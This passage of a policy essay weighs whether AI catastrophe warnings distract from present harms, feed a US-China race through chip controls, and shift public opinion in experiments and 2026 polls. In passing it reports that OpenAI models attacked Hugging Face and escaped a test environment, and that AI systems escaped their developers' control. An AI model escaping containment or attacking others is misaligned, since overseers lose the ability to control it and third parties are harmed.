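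The researchers do not seem to have been hoping for a result that would help people who warn of AI catastrophe. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* criticizes Hoes for announcing the result on social media with a dismissive reference to "sci-fi doom".

The experiments are a limited test of distraction because participants could rate every danger highly, while newspapers have limited space on their front pages. Participants read five headlines once, which is very different from following months of coverage, and they weren't drafting laws. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

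The first row of the table is also relevant to the advertising argument, which depends on warnings making people think AI is more powerful. The warnings did so by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But the question was about AI's power to do harm, and believing that AI could cause a catastrophe is very different from wanting to buy it or invest in it.

Two earlier checks had results similar to those of the Zurich experiments. Häggström describes a 2023 experiment in which people who had first encountered AI safety concerns were more supportive of tackling problems in AI ethics. He also cites Erich Grunewald, who looked at what happened outside the laboratory after the warnings of spring 2023.

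Grunewald found that prominent critics of AI's present harms seemed to gain Twitter followers faster during and after the wave of warnings. In 2021, the Ford Foundation granted the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it granted the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. President Biden's executive order on AI that October also covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs.

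Grunewald then compared Google searches on different subjects. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of their usual variation, searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by the same amount. For most subjects, he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. These estimates hold only if nothing else affected both sets of searches, and Grunewald admitted that something probably did. He also disclosed that he worked in AI governance and was closer to the people who worry about extinction.

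His best evidence of crowding out comes from the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction. The organisers said that existing international and national processes were better suited to dealing with misinformation, bias and automation. That division of work is reasonable if those processes are used to address these problems, but a summit can take up the time of the ministers who run them.

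None of this shows what a particular legislature would have done if nobody had warned about extinction. Attention also differs from support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that concern rose more in response to present harms such as job losses, so a campaign about extinction might miss potential supporters without taking any from another cause.

Lennard found it suspicious that executives renewed their warnings in September 2026, just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across the political spectrum. The executives may have hoped to change the subject. But that opposition had grown during more than three years of prominent warnings about extinction, so any distraction was too weak to prevent it.

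## How governments turn a warning into a national contest

A government that believes advanced AI could be catastrophic may try to limit it. It may also decide that the main danger is another country getting it first, and treat the warning as a reason to hurry. International relations scholars call part of this process *securitisation*, presenting an issue as a threat to national survival so that exceptional measures and secrecy seem justified.

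Whether people treat something as a security matter depends surprisingly little on how much harm it does. In *Against Aschenbrenner*, Deogin (2024) imagines a coal power station near a border whose smoke kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country. Nobody would expect the neighbour to bomb it. If the first country instead fired a missile that killed five people, the neighbour would seriously consider bombing the launch site.

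In rough outline, the process for AI would begin when someone officials trust tells them that the technology will decide whether their country survives. If they accept this, they would conclude that a rival must not have it first, and they could justify measures that ordinary politics would block, such as secret research, trade bans or removing safety rules. The rival's government would see these measures as hostile and start or enlarge its own programme, which the first government would then cite as proof that it was right. Both countries would then be moving faster, even if the rival was not racing at the start.

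The catastrophe narrative can supply the first step, because it describes a technology powerful enough to decide who survives. But the enemy in that narrative is the AI itself, so someone has to cast another country as the enemy instead. The political scientist Nathan Sears, whose work Deogin draws on, studied ten cases of possible threats to humanity, from atomic weapons to biodiversity loss. He found that people who wanted to protect everyone through restraint and shared rules usually had to compete with people who wanted to protect the nation through military strength. When the second group persuaded the great powers, the world generally failed to deal with the threat.

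Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh raised this concern early, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They treated talk of a race as a danger separate from an actual race, and thought the risks included careless development and conflict between states. They accepted that the talk reflected some real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) likewise argued that the story of an arms race was creating new risks. It opens with Vladimir Putin's 2017 prediction, which didn't rely on any theory of extinction, that the leading nation in AI would "become the ruler of the world".

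### From danger to urgency

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called "Situational Awareness", probably the best-known attempt to use the danger of AI as a reason to hurry. He expected AI to take over AI research and improve explosively, as many people who fear extinction do, and he wanted extra work on alignment while this was happening. But he thought the United States would have time for that work only if it was well ahead of China. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the country could use part of it to work on safety and then negotiate an international safety agreement from a position of strength.

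Deogin counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essays and six of "humanity". Of the seven uses of "existential", only one clearly referred to the danger AGI poses to humanity, and three referred to an "existential race" with China. Counting words is a crude method, but the results agree with what Aschenbrenner said. He was most worried that China or another adversary would steal the crucial AI system just before it began to improve itself.

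His plan has a weakness whatever one's view of China, because a lead makes a country safer only if its leaders choose to use it to improve safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern for alignment. Deogin doubts that any government would slow down later once it believed its survival depended on supremacy. Someone who has spent years telling officials that falling behind would be ruinous will find it hard to persuade them to give up part of their lead.

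In November 2024, five months after the essays appeared, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. The idea was much older than the essays, although the timing suggests a link. Transformer cites a *New Yorker* report that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep pace. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch." Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission, also advised the head of Palantir, which supplies AI to armed forces. The commissioners could therefore have reached their proposal through ordinary military and commercial arguments, without reading Aschenbrenner. His essays had a clearer effect on investment, because he soon started a hedge fund that now reportedly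 manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mostly in energy, chips and data centres.

Amodei has combined warnings of danger with calls for urgency more carefully. In January 2026 he published "The Adolescence of Technology", a 19,000-word essay that warned of AI seizing power, of autocrats using it for repression and of individuals using it to make biological weapons. Semafor summarised his advice as moving fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. He called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that authoritarian countries would carry on if companies in democracies stopped, and he saw no way to convince them otherwise. One reader thought this inconsistent, because Amodei had criticised pessimists for being too sure that AI would turn against people, yet seemed just as sure how governments would respond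 to a serious offer, which is equally hard to predict.

He also wanted to keep advanced chips from China. At Davos that month he compared selling them to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Digital Watch's *Amodei warns US AI chip exports to China risk national security*. In 2017 he had warned that a race between the two countries could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". When an interviewer for ChinaTalk asked how he had gone from that fear to supporting export controls, he said the two "aren't really opposed". He worries most about two countries that are level at every stage, because neither would have a reason to stop. On this view, holding China back would help prevent a close race. Some of the game models support him, because a narrow lead in those models leaves little room for precautions. But the models leave out how the country being held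 back would interpret the policy.

### Chip controls and the Action Plan

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. If people who fear AI catastrophe have greatly influenced any government policy, it is probably this one.

In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, technology policy analyst Paul Triolo traces the controls to two ideas. One was "compute governance", the proposal to control AI by controlling the chips it needs. AI alignment researchers had popularised it, partly to keep dangerous systems away from people who might misuse them, and in 2021 and 2022 its supporters came to focus on China. The other idea, which had spread widely among Washington's policymakers, was to look for "choke points", technologies that a rival needs and can't easily replace. Transformer, drawing on reporting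 by *Wired*, names Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford, among the officials and experts behind the controls.

But the government's official case was military. Triolo says it pointed to links between Chinese industry and the armed forces, and to supercomputers that could model weapons. He thinks the government misunderstood both, though he doesn't suggest it was hiding a fear of superintelligence. The military argument is still enough for many supporters. Feith (2026) testified to the US Senate in June that computing power would probably decide the competition with China, a view that doesn't depend on any opinion about extinction.

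The public warnings of 2023 can't have caused the controls, because the government announced them a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and five months before the pause letter. Any influence came through a few specialists who had thought about catastrophic risk and then worked in or near government.

Their ideas seem to have mattered more after ChatGPT came out. *Transformer* reports that senior officials became concerned about AGI and came to believe that it was near, would arrive suddenly and would give whoever built it a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom had developed that last idea years earlier, though Triolo notes that Bostrom wasn't writing about competition between great powers. By January 2025 Biden's advisers were telling *Axios* that all their decisions were aimed at stopping China from "beating us to the AI punch".

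This is good evidence that ideas from the catastrophe narrative intensified a national contest. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two of the research centres that helped shape the policy. The foundation is also Transformer's main funder, so the magazine had little to gain by exaggerating its part in a policy the magazine criticises.

The controls also slowed one competitor. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, saying in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." He has also said Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. Feith told the Senate that China's best chips were falling further behind America's, in significant part because of the controls.

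Triolo thinks the controls have done too much harm. He argues that they have encouraged Huawei to rebuild China's chip industry, obstructed international work on safety and made a conflict over Taiwan more likely. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and Chinese responses as a snowball effect, in which a cornered China looks for ways to put pressure on the United States. So the controls may have slowed China's capability gains while making both governments more determined to compete. Whether that is a good trade depends a good deal on whether one cares more about the next few years or the longer term.

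Catastrophe arguments had much less to do with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes that the plan's cover carried the slogan "Winning the Race". According to Lawfare, the plan opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, and reasons that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits, which does not require superintelligence. Vice President JD Vance did use the language of survival, but about China, when he warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

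The same administration let Nvidia resume sales to China of its H20 chip, which it had banned in April 2025, and later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 under certain conditions. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to develop its own. These officials treated AI as an export industry with military uses. They would hardly have let their country's main competitor buy these chips if they had believed that the first country to reach superintelligence would rule the world.

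Anthropic wanted a stricter policy. After DeepSeek released an unexpectedly good model in January 2025, Amodei called limits on China's access to AI chips "existentially important", as reported in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'*. Microsoft and Nvidia disagreed, according to Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*. Companies that talk least about extinction can still use the race as an argument when it suits them. The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay against safety regulation, wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI" was China winning global dominance. Evidently, many people in Washington accept the race narrative but reject the catastrophe narrative.

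### Whether China is racing

A warning that makes Americans fear a Chinese race to superintelligence could do little harm if China were already racing. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the question of whether China is racing. In a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, he argued that the idea of the United States and China racing to dominate the world started as "a fiction" and largely remains one. A race between them requires both to take part, but he found that almost everyone promoting the strong form of the story was in the West. The race to AGI he could see was mainly between American companies. He also noted that many of the people warning about China stood to gain from the investment and looser rules they recommended.

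The public record mostly supports him. Transformer, in an article based on its writer's research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, reports that China's main planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The five-year plan that China released in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI on the American model would require. Some leading Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, think that AGI will need a body to act in the physical world, in which case buying ever more chips to train language models is not the obvious way to build it.

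Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, want to build AGI, but they have far less money than their American rivals. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, argues in a Lowy Institute piece that Chinese laboratories are close enough behind to follow if an American one reaches superintelligence. He doubts that the first country to get there would keep a monopoly, since the United States lost its monopoly on the atomic bomb. Amadori and colleagues also cite a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan in investment and a report that Beijing told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. The travel advice, at least, looks like securitisation.

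A secret programme wouldn't appear in a five-year plan, but Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, didn't see the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. It is harder to tell whether China is holding back by choice or because it has too few chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that spreading AI through the economy suits a country with strong industry and less computing power. If the government adopted this strategy because of the chip shortage, it might change it if the shortage ended. In that case, the chip controls would be helping to prevent the race, although their critics accuse them of causing it.

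On balance, China is competing hard to build and sell good AI, but there is little sign that its government is trying to reach superintelligence first. That could change if Chinese officials come to believe what American ones say. Transformer reports that when the American Action Plan came out in the summer of 2025, during an AI conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is one person's remark, but it describes how the announcement weakened the people in China who were most likely to want restraint.

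### The calls for a slowdown in September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei asked the industry to slow the improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up. He proposed that democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments too, as far as possible. Eight months earlier, he had called a substantial slowdown untenable. He said he had changed his mind about the pace because AI was speeding up its own development and because OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face.

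In the same essay, he asked the US government not to sell China powerful chips or the machines for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. He wrote that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger". The essay therefore gave readers in Beijing and Washington both the catastrophe narrative and the race narrative, and they could respond to either.

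China's commerce ministry responded to the part about chips by calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Stan remarks that the ministry responded to one executive's blog as if the American government had written it. Liu Shaoshan, one of three researchers who commented for the state-run newspaper *Global Times*, offered a reason, saying that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" when people believe its technology will decide both a country's security and the fate of civilisation. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese models.

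Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, was less specific, saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the global governance of AI. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) reports his remarks alongside those of analysts who thought the executives were trying to turn a temporary lead into permanent barriers for everyone else.

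These reactions fit the step in which a rival sees hostility, but they are weak evidence that the warning caused that perception. Beijing would probably have condemned new limits on chips whoever proposed them, and the *Global Times* chose which researchers to quote. None of these officials or researchers announced that China would now build faster. Amodei could also reply that no American government would accept a slowdown that let China catch up, so tighter controls might be necessary to get any slowdown at all. But the agreement he eventually wants would require China to accept a pace that keeps it behind.

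When President Trump was asked the next day whether the industry should slow down or face more regulation, he said that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that "won't happen", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, though he allowed that "we could put guardrails." He rejected the danger and repeated a view about China that his administration had put on the cover of its plan 14 months earlier. If warnings drive governments to race, one would expect a leader to accept the danger and conclude that his country must get there first. There is no sign that the warning sped him up, though it did not slow him down that day either.

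A warning with no demand for chip controls would make a cleaner test. Senator Bernie Sanders came close to giving one in the spring of 2026, when he called for international cooperation on AI regulation at a Capitol Hill event with two Chinese scientists. American conservatives criticised him for "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, and the head of a group funded by Meta said that lawmakers who wanted more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Chinese scientists could take part more easily because Sanders didn't describe AI as a race with China, but other Americans still described it that way.

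The two governments traded accusations, but in September they also announced a hotline for AI incidents. The hotline shouldn't be credited to Amodei's essay, since the governments were already considering official talks on AI in May. It doesn't limit what either country builds, but it means both governments saw some danger in AI that they would rather manage together, even while they competed.

### What fear of the bomb did

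People on both sides of this argument appeal to the history of nuclear weapons. In August 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed. They told him that uranium might be used to make "extremely powerful bombs of a new type", and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. Roosevelt set up a small committee, which began with $6,000 for experiments. The Manhattan Project started only in 1942, after British scientists had concluded that a bomb was practicable, so the letter alone had less effect than people often assume. But fear of a German bomb brought many physicists into the project and kept them there.

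Germany had a nuclear programme, but in 1942 it decided against an industrial effort to build a bomb. Allied investigators learned late in 1944 that it was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the Manhattan Project, but almost all his colleagues stayed. Fear of a German bomb had been reasonable in 1939, but the project it helped to start continued after that fear had gone. The project also gave the Soviet Union something to fear, and the Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949.

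Most people who warn of AI catastrophe would object that they are asking governments not to build dangerous AI, whereas Szilard and Einstein wanted their government to look into building the atomic bomb first. Aschenbrenner is a closer match, and he compared his own circle to "Szilard and Oppenheimer and Teller". Deogin finds this an odd choice of heroes, since Szilard and Oppenheimer later tried and failed to make the world safe from the bomb. In the 1980s Teller helped persuade Washington of claims about Soviet capabilities that turned out to be false.

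Fear also helped to produce limits, though not at first. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union refused, and the scientists who had campaigned for international control lost to people who wanted a national arsenal. Later, alarm about radioactive fallout built support for the 1963 test-ban treaty. Sears counts efforts against nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, nuclear winter and the ozone hole as at least partial successes for the view that everyone was in danger.

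Matthew Rendall argues in *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in* that fear didn't prevent the bomb partly because, when scientists invented it, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity's existence. He thinks the same may be true of AI. If he is right, early warnings are valuable to the extent that they produce agreement about the danger before governments commit to the technology. That is a good argument for warning people, provided the warning doesn't also convince them that a rival is about to win.

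AI may be harder to limit than bombs. Rendall and colleagues note that planes and missiles are much easier for inspectors to count than AI is to measure, and that better methods may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) concludes that traditional arms control is a poor fit for AGI, and suggests new arrangements such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

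Nuclear limits also took a long time. The test-ban treaty came 18 years after Hiroshima, when the two superpowers already had tens of thousands of warheads. People who expect to lose control of a superintelligence don't think there would be a second chance, so fear that produced limits this slowly would be of little use to them.

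## What warnings do to public opinion

Alarm about radioactive fallout helped produce the test-ban treaty because many ordinary people shared it. Warnings about AI could slow its development in a similar way, but only if they change what people believe and people then care enough to press governments or companies to act.

### Opinion before and after a warning

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public lecture at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, one of the book's two authors, argued for 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. He then talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and had collected objections from colleagues, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's views before and after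 the lecture.

An anonymous survey asked people twice how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if AI companies continued largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%. Among the 89 who answered both times, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 stayed in the same range. The share who strongly agreed that the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

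The change depended on how much people already knew about the subject:

| Prior familiarity with the argument | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

These groups had started with similar estimates, but the newcomers ended up more alarmed than the people who knew the arguments best. The last row reflects only two people who changed their minds, too few to show that experts find the case weaker. Still, the general pattern makes sense, since someone who has heard an argument many times has less to learn from hearing it again. If the pattern holds elsewhere, warnings mostly affect people who are new to them, and campaigners gain little by repeating them to the same audience.

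The audience was unusual. People had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their median estimate before it began was about 50%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%, though that question didn't tell them to assume that companies would continue unimpeded. Only half of the audience completed both surveys, and those who skipped the second may have been less impressed. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, so some people may have given the answer they thought he wanted. Without a comparison group or a later survey, the study can't show how much of the change came from the arguments or how long it lasted.

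*AI x-risk in the news*, a study by the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of such dangers, tested shorter warnings on a less committed audience. In April 2023, the Observatory recruited 350 Americans online and showed each of seven news items to a different group of 50. Before and after seeing their item, participants listed three events that could cause human extinction within a century. The share who became more aware of AI as a possible cause ranged from about 30%, for two items from Fox News, to 52%, for one from *The Economist*. Average estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose by 4 to 11 points, with the largest rise after an article by Yudkowsky in *Time*.

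The Observatory noticed that items from outlets people trusted tended to have larger effects. More than 80% of participants expressed some trust in *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC or *Time*, compared with about 58% for Fox. But the items also differed in what they said and who said it, and with 50 people in each group, some of the differences could be due to chance. The measure also tends to overstate awareness, because people who have just read about AI and extinction will naturally think of AI when asked to list causes of extinction.

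Arguments alone seem to change opinion much less. For *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, the research group AI Impacts showed each participant one of eleven short arguments. On average, the arguments raised estimates of the risk by about 1.3 points. A fifth of participants raised their estimates, but 15% lowered them.

One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, which claimed only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. The researchers introduced it, like the rest, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. Participants rated it the third most compelling, and it raised their estimates more than two of the real arguments did. These studies may therefore partly measure how people react to hearing that there is an argument for danger, regardless of its content.

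In an early round of the same AI Impacts project, 40 people saw counterarguments listed under each argument. Three times as many lowered their estimates as raised them. Kestin also put objections to Soares at Harvard, but Soares was there to answer them. AI Impacts calls its work a "small and scrappy poll", so the reversal needs a proper test. It matters because real warnings usually reach people along with a rebuttal.

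The highest figures come from asking people whether they have changed their minds. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot experiment in which participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. At Harvard, the researchers compared each person's two answers, and only a third gave a higher answer after an hour. People remember their earlier opinions poorly, and they may report a change to please a researcher who clearly hopes for one.

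### Experiments on catastrophe and on China

Randomised experiments avoid most of these problems because the people who read a warning are otherwise like those who don't. In Hoes and Gilardi's Zurich experiments, headlines about extinction had a modest effect on belief, but that doesn't show whether anyone became more willing to slow AI down.

An experiment from about 2018 comes closer to testing the catastrophe narrative against the race narrative. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that all participants first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. Some then read one of three short news articles. One quoted a security official who wanted the United States to invest heavily to stay ahead. The other two warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. One of these quoted Musk, and the other quoted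 Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI even if this made the race worse, and whether it should cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some of its advantages. The article quoting Musk reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. The other two articles made little difference to either answer.

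This is mildly encouraging for people who issue warnings, because a warning reduced support for racing and the nationalist article didn't increase it. But the experiment tested three articles on two questions, so one clear result out of six could be luck, particularly since the Hawking article described the same danger and didn't have the same effect. The experiment also can't show the effect of the race narrative, because even the control group had read that a race was beginning. And the warnings were about a war between people, not a loss of control over AI.

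Many participants saw no conflict between the two policies. Of those who agreed with cooperation, 29% also wanted more military investment, and answers to the two questions were almost unrelated. Newer surveys show the same mixture. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concluded that the public broadly accepts the White House's picture of a race, and that people more familiar with AI applications care more about winning it. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found less enthusiasm, with 43% of Americans saying it was extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in AI and 22% saying it was not too important or not important at all. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to consider it important (54% compared with 34%).

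When pollsters make people choose between AI safety and goals such as innovation or staying ahead of China, people usually choose safety. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research, in which a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead as a result. The firm had found much the same in March 2025, when most voters also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries, including China, to judge hypothetical sets of rules whose features the researchers varied at random. On average, they preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones.

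Most Americans therefore accept some of the race narrative but don't give it priority. That makes a warning less likely to turn the public in favour of racing, though none of these surveys tested this directly. An experiment could test it by giving one group a warning about loss of control, a second group the same warning with a passage about China, and a third group neither, then asking all three about a slowdown.

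It is also uncertain how much fear of AI increases support for limits. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found that people who see AI as a high risk are more likely to want regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found a similar link in a 2023 American survey that asked about slowing AI development and banning advanced AI. These are correlations, and a person who dislikes AI for another reason may both call it risky and want it restricted.

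### The polls of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation post in the second week of September 2026 gave pollsters an unusually prominent warning to ask about. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on 30 September. It found that 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). A larger majority, 86%, supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Thirty percent said American companies should stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% said the companies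 should slow down.

The phrase "could potentially" makes the question about survival easy to agree with. A person can be somewhat concerned about something they consider very unlikely. When Quinnipiac asked which of two dangers concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing harm by themselves. The first group's concern could support quite different policies, such as keeping powerful models away from criminals or from China.

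In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, conducted between 24 and 28 September with a margin of error of 2.9 points, 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly under half said so about competing with China (Fortune, 2026, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*).

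Earlier polls make it doubtful that these figures reflect fear caused by the warnings. In February, seven months before Coxon's post, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63%. YouGov (2026) found 71% on a similar question in May. Pew's result isn't strictly comparable with AP-NORC's, because Pew also let people say they weren't sure and 16% did, but there is no sign of a jump.

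Quinnipiac allows a cleaner comparison because it has repeated one of its questions. In September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) gives the March figure as 55%, up 11 points from April 2025. Most of the rise therefore came before the autumn warnings, during a year when people also worried about jobs and schools. Pew Research Center (2026) found hardly any change on another repeated question, with 50% of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2025 and 52% a year later.

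Coxon's post may still have had an effect. Neither of the repeated questions is about extinction, and Pew didn't ask the second one again after September in the series quoted here.

 

Opposite shifts among Democrats and Republicans could also cancel out in the national average. In YouGov's survey at the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. Some Republicans may have followed President Trump, who rejected a slowdown in mid-September. But the two pollsters worded the question differently, and that alone could account for much of the gap between the polls.

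### Agreeing with a warning and thinking about it

Most Americans agreed with the catastrophe narrative long before 2026, at least when pollsters asked them about it. Kestin and Soares note that in a national poll in July 2023, 70% of voters endorsed the extinction statement's call to make the risk a global priority. That left little room for later warnings to raise the number.

Warnings had far more room to raise *salience*, meaning how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. As a rough measure of this, the Existential Risk Observatory has asked samples of about 300 Americans since December 2022 to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century, without mentioning AI. The share who named AI was 7% at first, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in a 2026 survey. So in 2023, when 70% of voters agreed that preventing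 extinction from AI should be a global priority, only about one person in eight named AI unprompted.

The Observatory warns that some participants don't take the question seriously and that the 34% means little by itself. The trend is more informative. In the year after April 2023, awareness grew by only three points, which is within sampling error, despite the extinction statement and the heavy publicity around it. It grew by ten points between the last two surveys, a period of rapid progress in which AI systems also escaped their developers' control. The Observatory suspects that these events and their coverage caused the rise. If so, warnings may spread best just after AI has done something that makes them easier to believe.

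The share of Americans who are angry about AI has also risen, from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026).

Agreement can still be shallow, because it can depend on the alternative offered. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, a group that studies and promotes AI regulation. In the survey, 63% preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation, but only 21% preferred the ban to mandatory safety standards. Most of the people who chose the ban over no regulation were rejecting an absence of rules, so quoting the 63% as support for a pause would be a misreading.

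### Why one resignation reached so many people

Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and within days his post had more than 100 million views. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with the response to earlier departures. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which said much the same, had 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", reached about 1 million in two days. View counts don't show how many people read a post, since one person can see it several times or scroll past it, but Coxon's post had more than 16 times as many views as Leike's.

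Coxon was an insider who had given up his job, so readers couldn't easily dismiss him as ignorant or self-interested. But Leike, Sharma and Hinton were insiders too, and Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, was much better known. Being an insider may have been necessary for a post like this to spread, but it can't explain why Coxon's spread so much further than theirs.

The support from Coxon's colleagues was more unusual. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team of alignment researchers at Anthropic, backed him publicly, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". A company can portray one departing employee as disgruntled, but less easily when current employees agree with him. In July, after two OpenAI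 models reportedly escaped a test environment, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had also signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI. Still, Coxon's post had already drawn attention when his colleagues responded, so their support was partly a result of its reach.

Lichtenberg puts most weight on anger about data centres, the huge buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Data centres weren't a political issue when Hinton resigned in 2023. Three opinion trackers found that Americans turned against them in February and March 2026, when opinion went from an even three-way split to majority opposition. By the time Coxon posted, 77% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity rates, and other polls put opposition to a local data centre at 71% or more. The Annenberg Public Policy Center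 found only 49% opposed and 21% in favour, but it counted the other 30% as neutral.

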